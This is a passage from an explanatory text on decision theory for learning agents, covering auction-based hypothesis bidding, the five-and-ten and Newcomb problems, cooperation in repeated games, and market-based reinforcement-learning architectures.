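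An auction can produce such an agent. Each hypothesis has an account that starts at zero. In every round, it recommends an action and bids the reward it promises, or its whole balance if that is lower. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the bid as its own estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance each round, for example 1/(n·i²) in round n for the ith hypothesis.

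In the five-and-ten problem, suppose the first hypothesis recommends the five and promises 0.5, and the second recommends the ten and promises 1. Both bid 0 in the first round. Suppose the agent breaks the tie in favour of the five.

| Round | Bid for the five | Bid for the ten | Agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.458 | 5 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.521 | 10 |
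| 6 | 0.5 | 1 | 10 |

The allowance covers the first test. Taking the ten then earns 1, so the second hypothesis has enough for its full bid and wins every later round. Garrabrant's rich trader couldn't keep this agent from taking the ten, because a low promise can't win an auction or stop another hypothesis from bidding.

A hypothesis that promises too much loses money each time it wins. Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate this with the Simplified Adversarial Offer, in which one option pays 0.5, and the other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option on this problem and 0 otherwise. Like the contrary agent, a deterministic agent that knew the value of both options would have no consistent prediction of its own choice. The auction avoids this because it never uses what the untaken option would have paid. If the second hypothesis now promises 1 for the risky option, with the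 same allowances, it wins in rounds 5, 34, 249 and about 1,840, and gets nothing each time. The tests never stop, but they become so rare that the agent takes the safe option in almost every round.

### Why the promises matter

A random test is fair because it doesn't favour one kind of round over another. Without randomness, an agent that compared hypotheses by their average rewards could misjudge them. Suppose the agent picks one of two numbers and earns that number. In odd rounds the choice is between 0.2 and 0.4, and in even rounds between 0.6 and 0.9. One hypothesis always recommends the larger number. The other does so in odd rounds but recommends 0.6 in even rounds. If the agent tests the first only in odd rounds and the second only in even rounds, the first averages 0.4 and the second 0.6, so the worse hypothesis looks better.

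Promises remove this bias because the agent compares each reward with what the hypothesis promised for that round. The first hypothesis can promise 0.4 in odd rounds and 0.9 in even ones, and keep both promises. Once it has enough money, it outbids the other hypothesis in the even rounds.

Oesterheld and colleagues concede that artificial agents can nearly always randomise in practice, but they don't want a theory of rational choice to depend on it. They prove that if some option reliably gives at least a certain reward whenever the agent takes it, and efficient programs can identify the option and the amount, the agent gets at least that much reward on average in the long run. The same holds for the average reward of options whose rewards are random or look random to the agent, such as bets on distant digits of π.

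The first of these guarantees leads the agent to take one box in Newcomb's problem, whereas learners that explore separately tend to take both. When the agent tests taking one box, that test is its real choice for the round, so a predictor who can foresee it fills the box. If the predictor knew only the agent's usual habit, the box would be empty on the rare rounds when the agent tested taking one box, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

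An agent of this kind needs slightly more computing time than its hypotheses. Without that extra time, a hypothesis could predict the agent's action, recommend a different one and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never test that hypothesis, which would violate the second condition.

The guarantees also apply only in the limit. With the allowances above, the tenth hypothesis would need about 3 × 10²¹ rounds before it could first outbid a reliable promise of 0.5. A designer can choose larger allowances, but the average amount given out per round has to fall to zero, or the agent's estimates could stay too high.

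### What happens in games

Two agents that meet these conditions can learn to cooperate. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, in a repeated two-player game, each agent's average payoff is eventually at least what it could guarantee with a single fixed action. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, always defecting guarantees 1. They also prove that for any pattern of play that gives both players more than this guaranteed payoff, some pair of agents meets the conditions and converges to a pattern as close to it as one likes. Such patterns include always cooperating, which gives each player 2, but also both cooperating in one round out of ten and both defecting in the rest, which gives each only 1.1.

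Cooperation in this proof depends on when the tests happen. Suppose both agents estimate 1.5 and cooperate in most rounds. They coordinate their rare tests so that whenever one agent tests a hypothesis that promises more than 1.5, the other defects. An agent testing a hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises 3 then receives 1, and can reject the hypothesis. If the tests happened while the other agent was cooperating, the agent would receive the promised 3 and joint cooperation would break down.

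The theorem therefore shows that the two conditions allow cooperation, but gives no reason to expect cooperation from two agents that run separate auctions. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether the frequencies of the agents' actions converge to the usual equilibria of game theory.

The agents in this theory care only about the current round, so their cooperation doesn't come from fear of later punishment. For the same reason, the theory is a poor guide to traps. If a hypothesis recommends pressing a fatal button and promises a reward of 1, its allowance will eventually be large enough to make the agent test it, unless the agent already expects to earn 1.

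### Auctions over many steps

*Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) describes an auction that gives actions credit for later rewards. Small programs bid at each step for the right to act. The winner pays its bid to the previous winner, collects the reward from its own action, and receives the next winner's bid. A program can profit from an action with no immediate reward if that action leads to a situation that another program will pay for.

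In the sink-or-swim problem, a program that swims well would bid up to 1 for control once the agent is in the water. A program that recommends jumping could then bid almost 1 on the shore, more than the 0.5 that staying is worth. The price of being in the water would lead the agent to jump, without a separate prediction of whether it would swim. But someone has to fund the first jump, and the swimming program needs enough money to make its bid. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh suggest adding programs one at a time, each with an allowance.

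They offer this as a research proposal, and the guarantees for one-round decisions don't automatically carry over. They also suggest that a market could improve any part of a learner, including its settings, because a trader who made a useful change would profit from it, though they acknowledge that this claim needs formal results. If the allowance were one of those settings, the dispute over self-modification would arise again within the market. A trader could profit immediately by cutting off the money for failed tests, while the benefit of a successful test might come much later and go to someone else.
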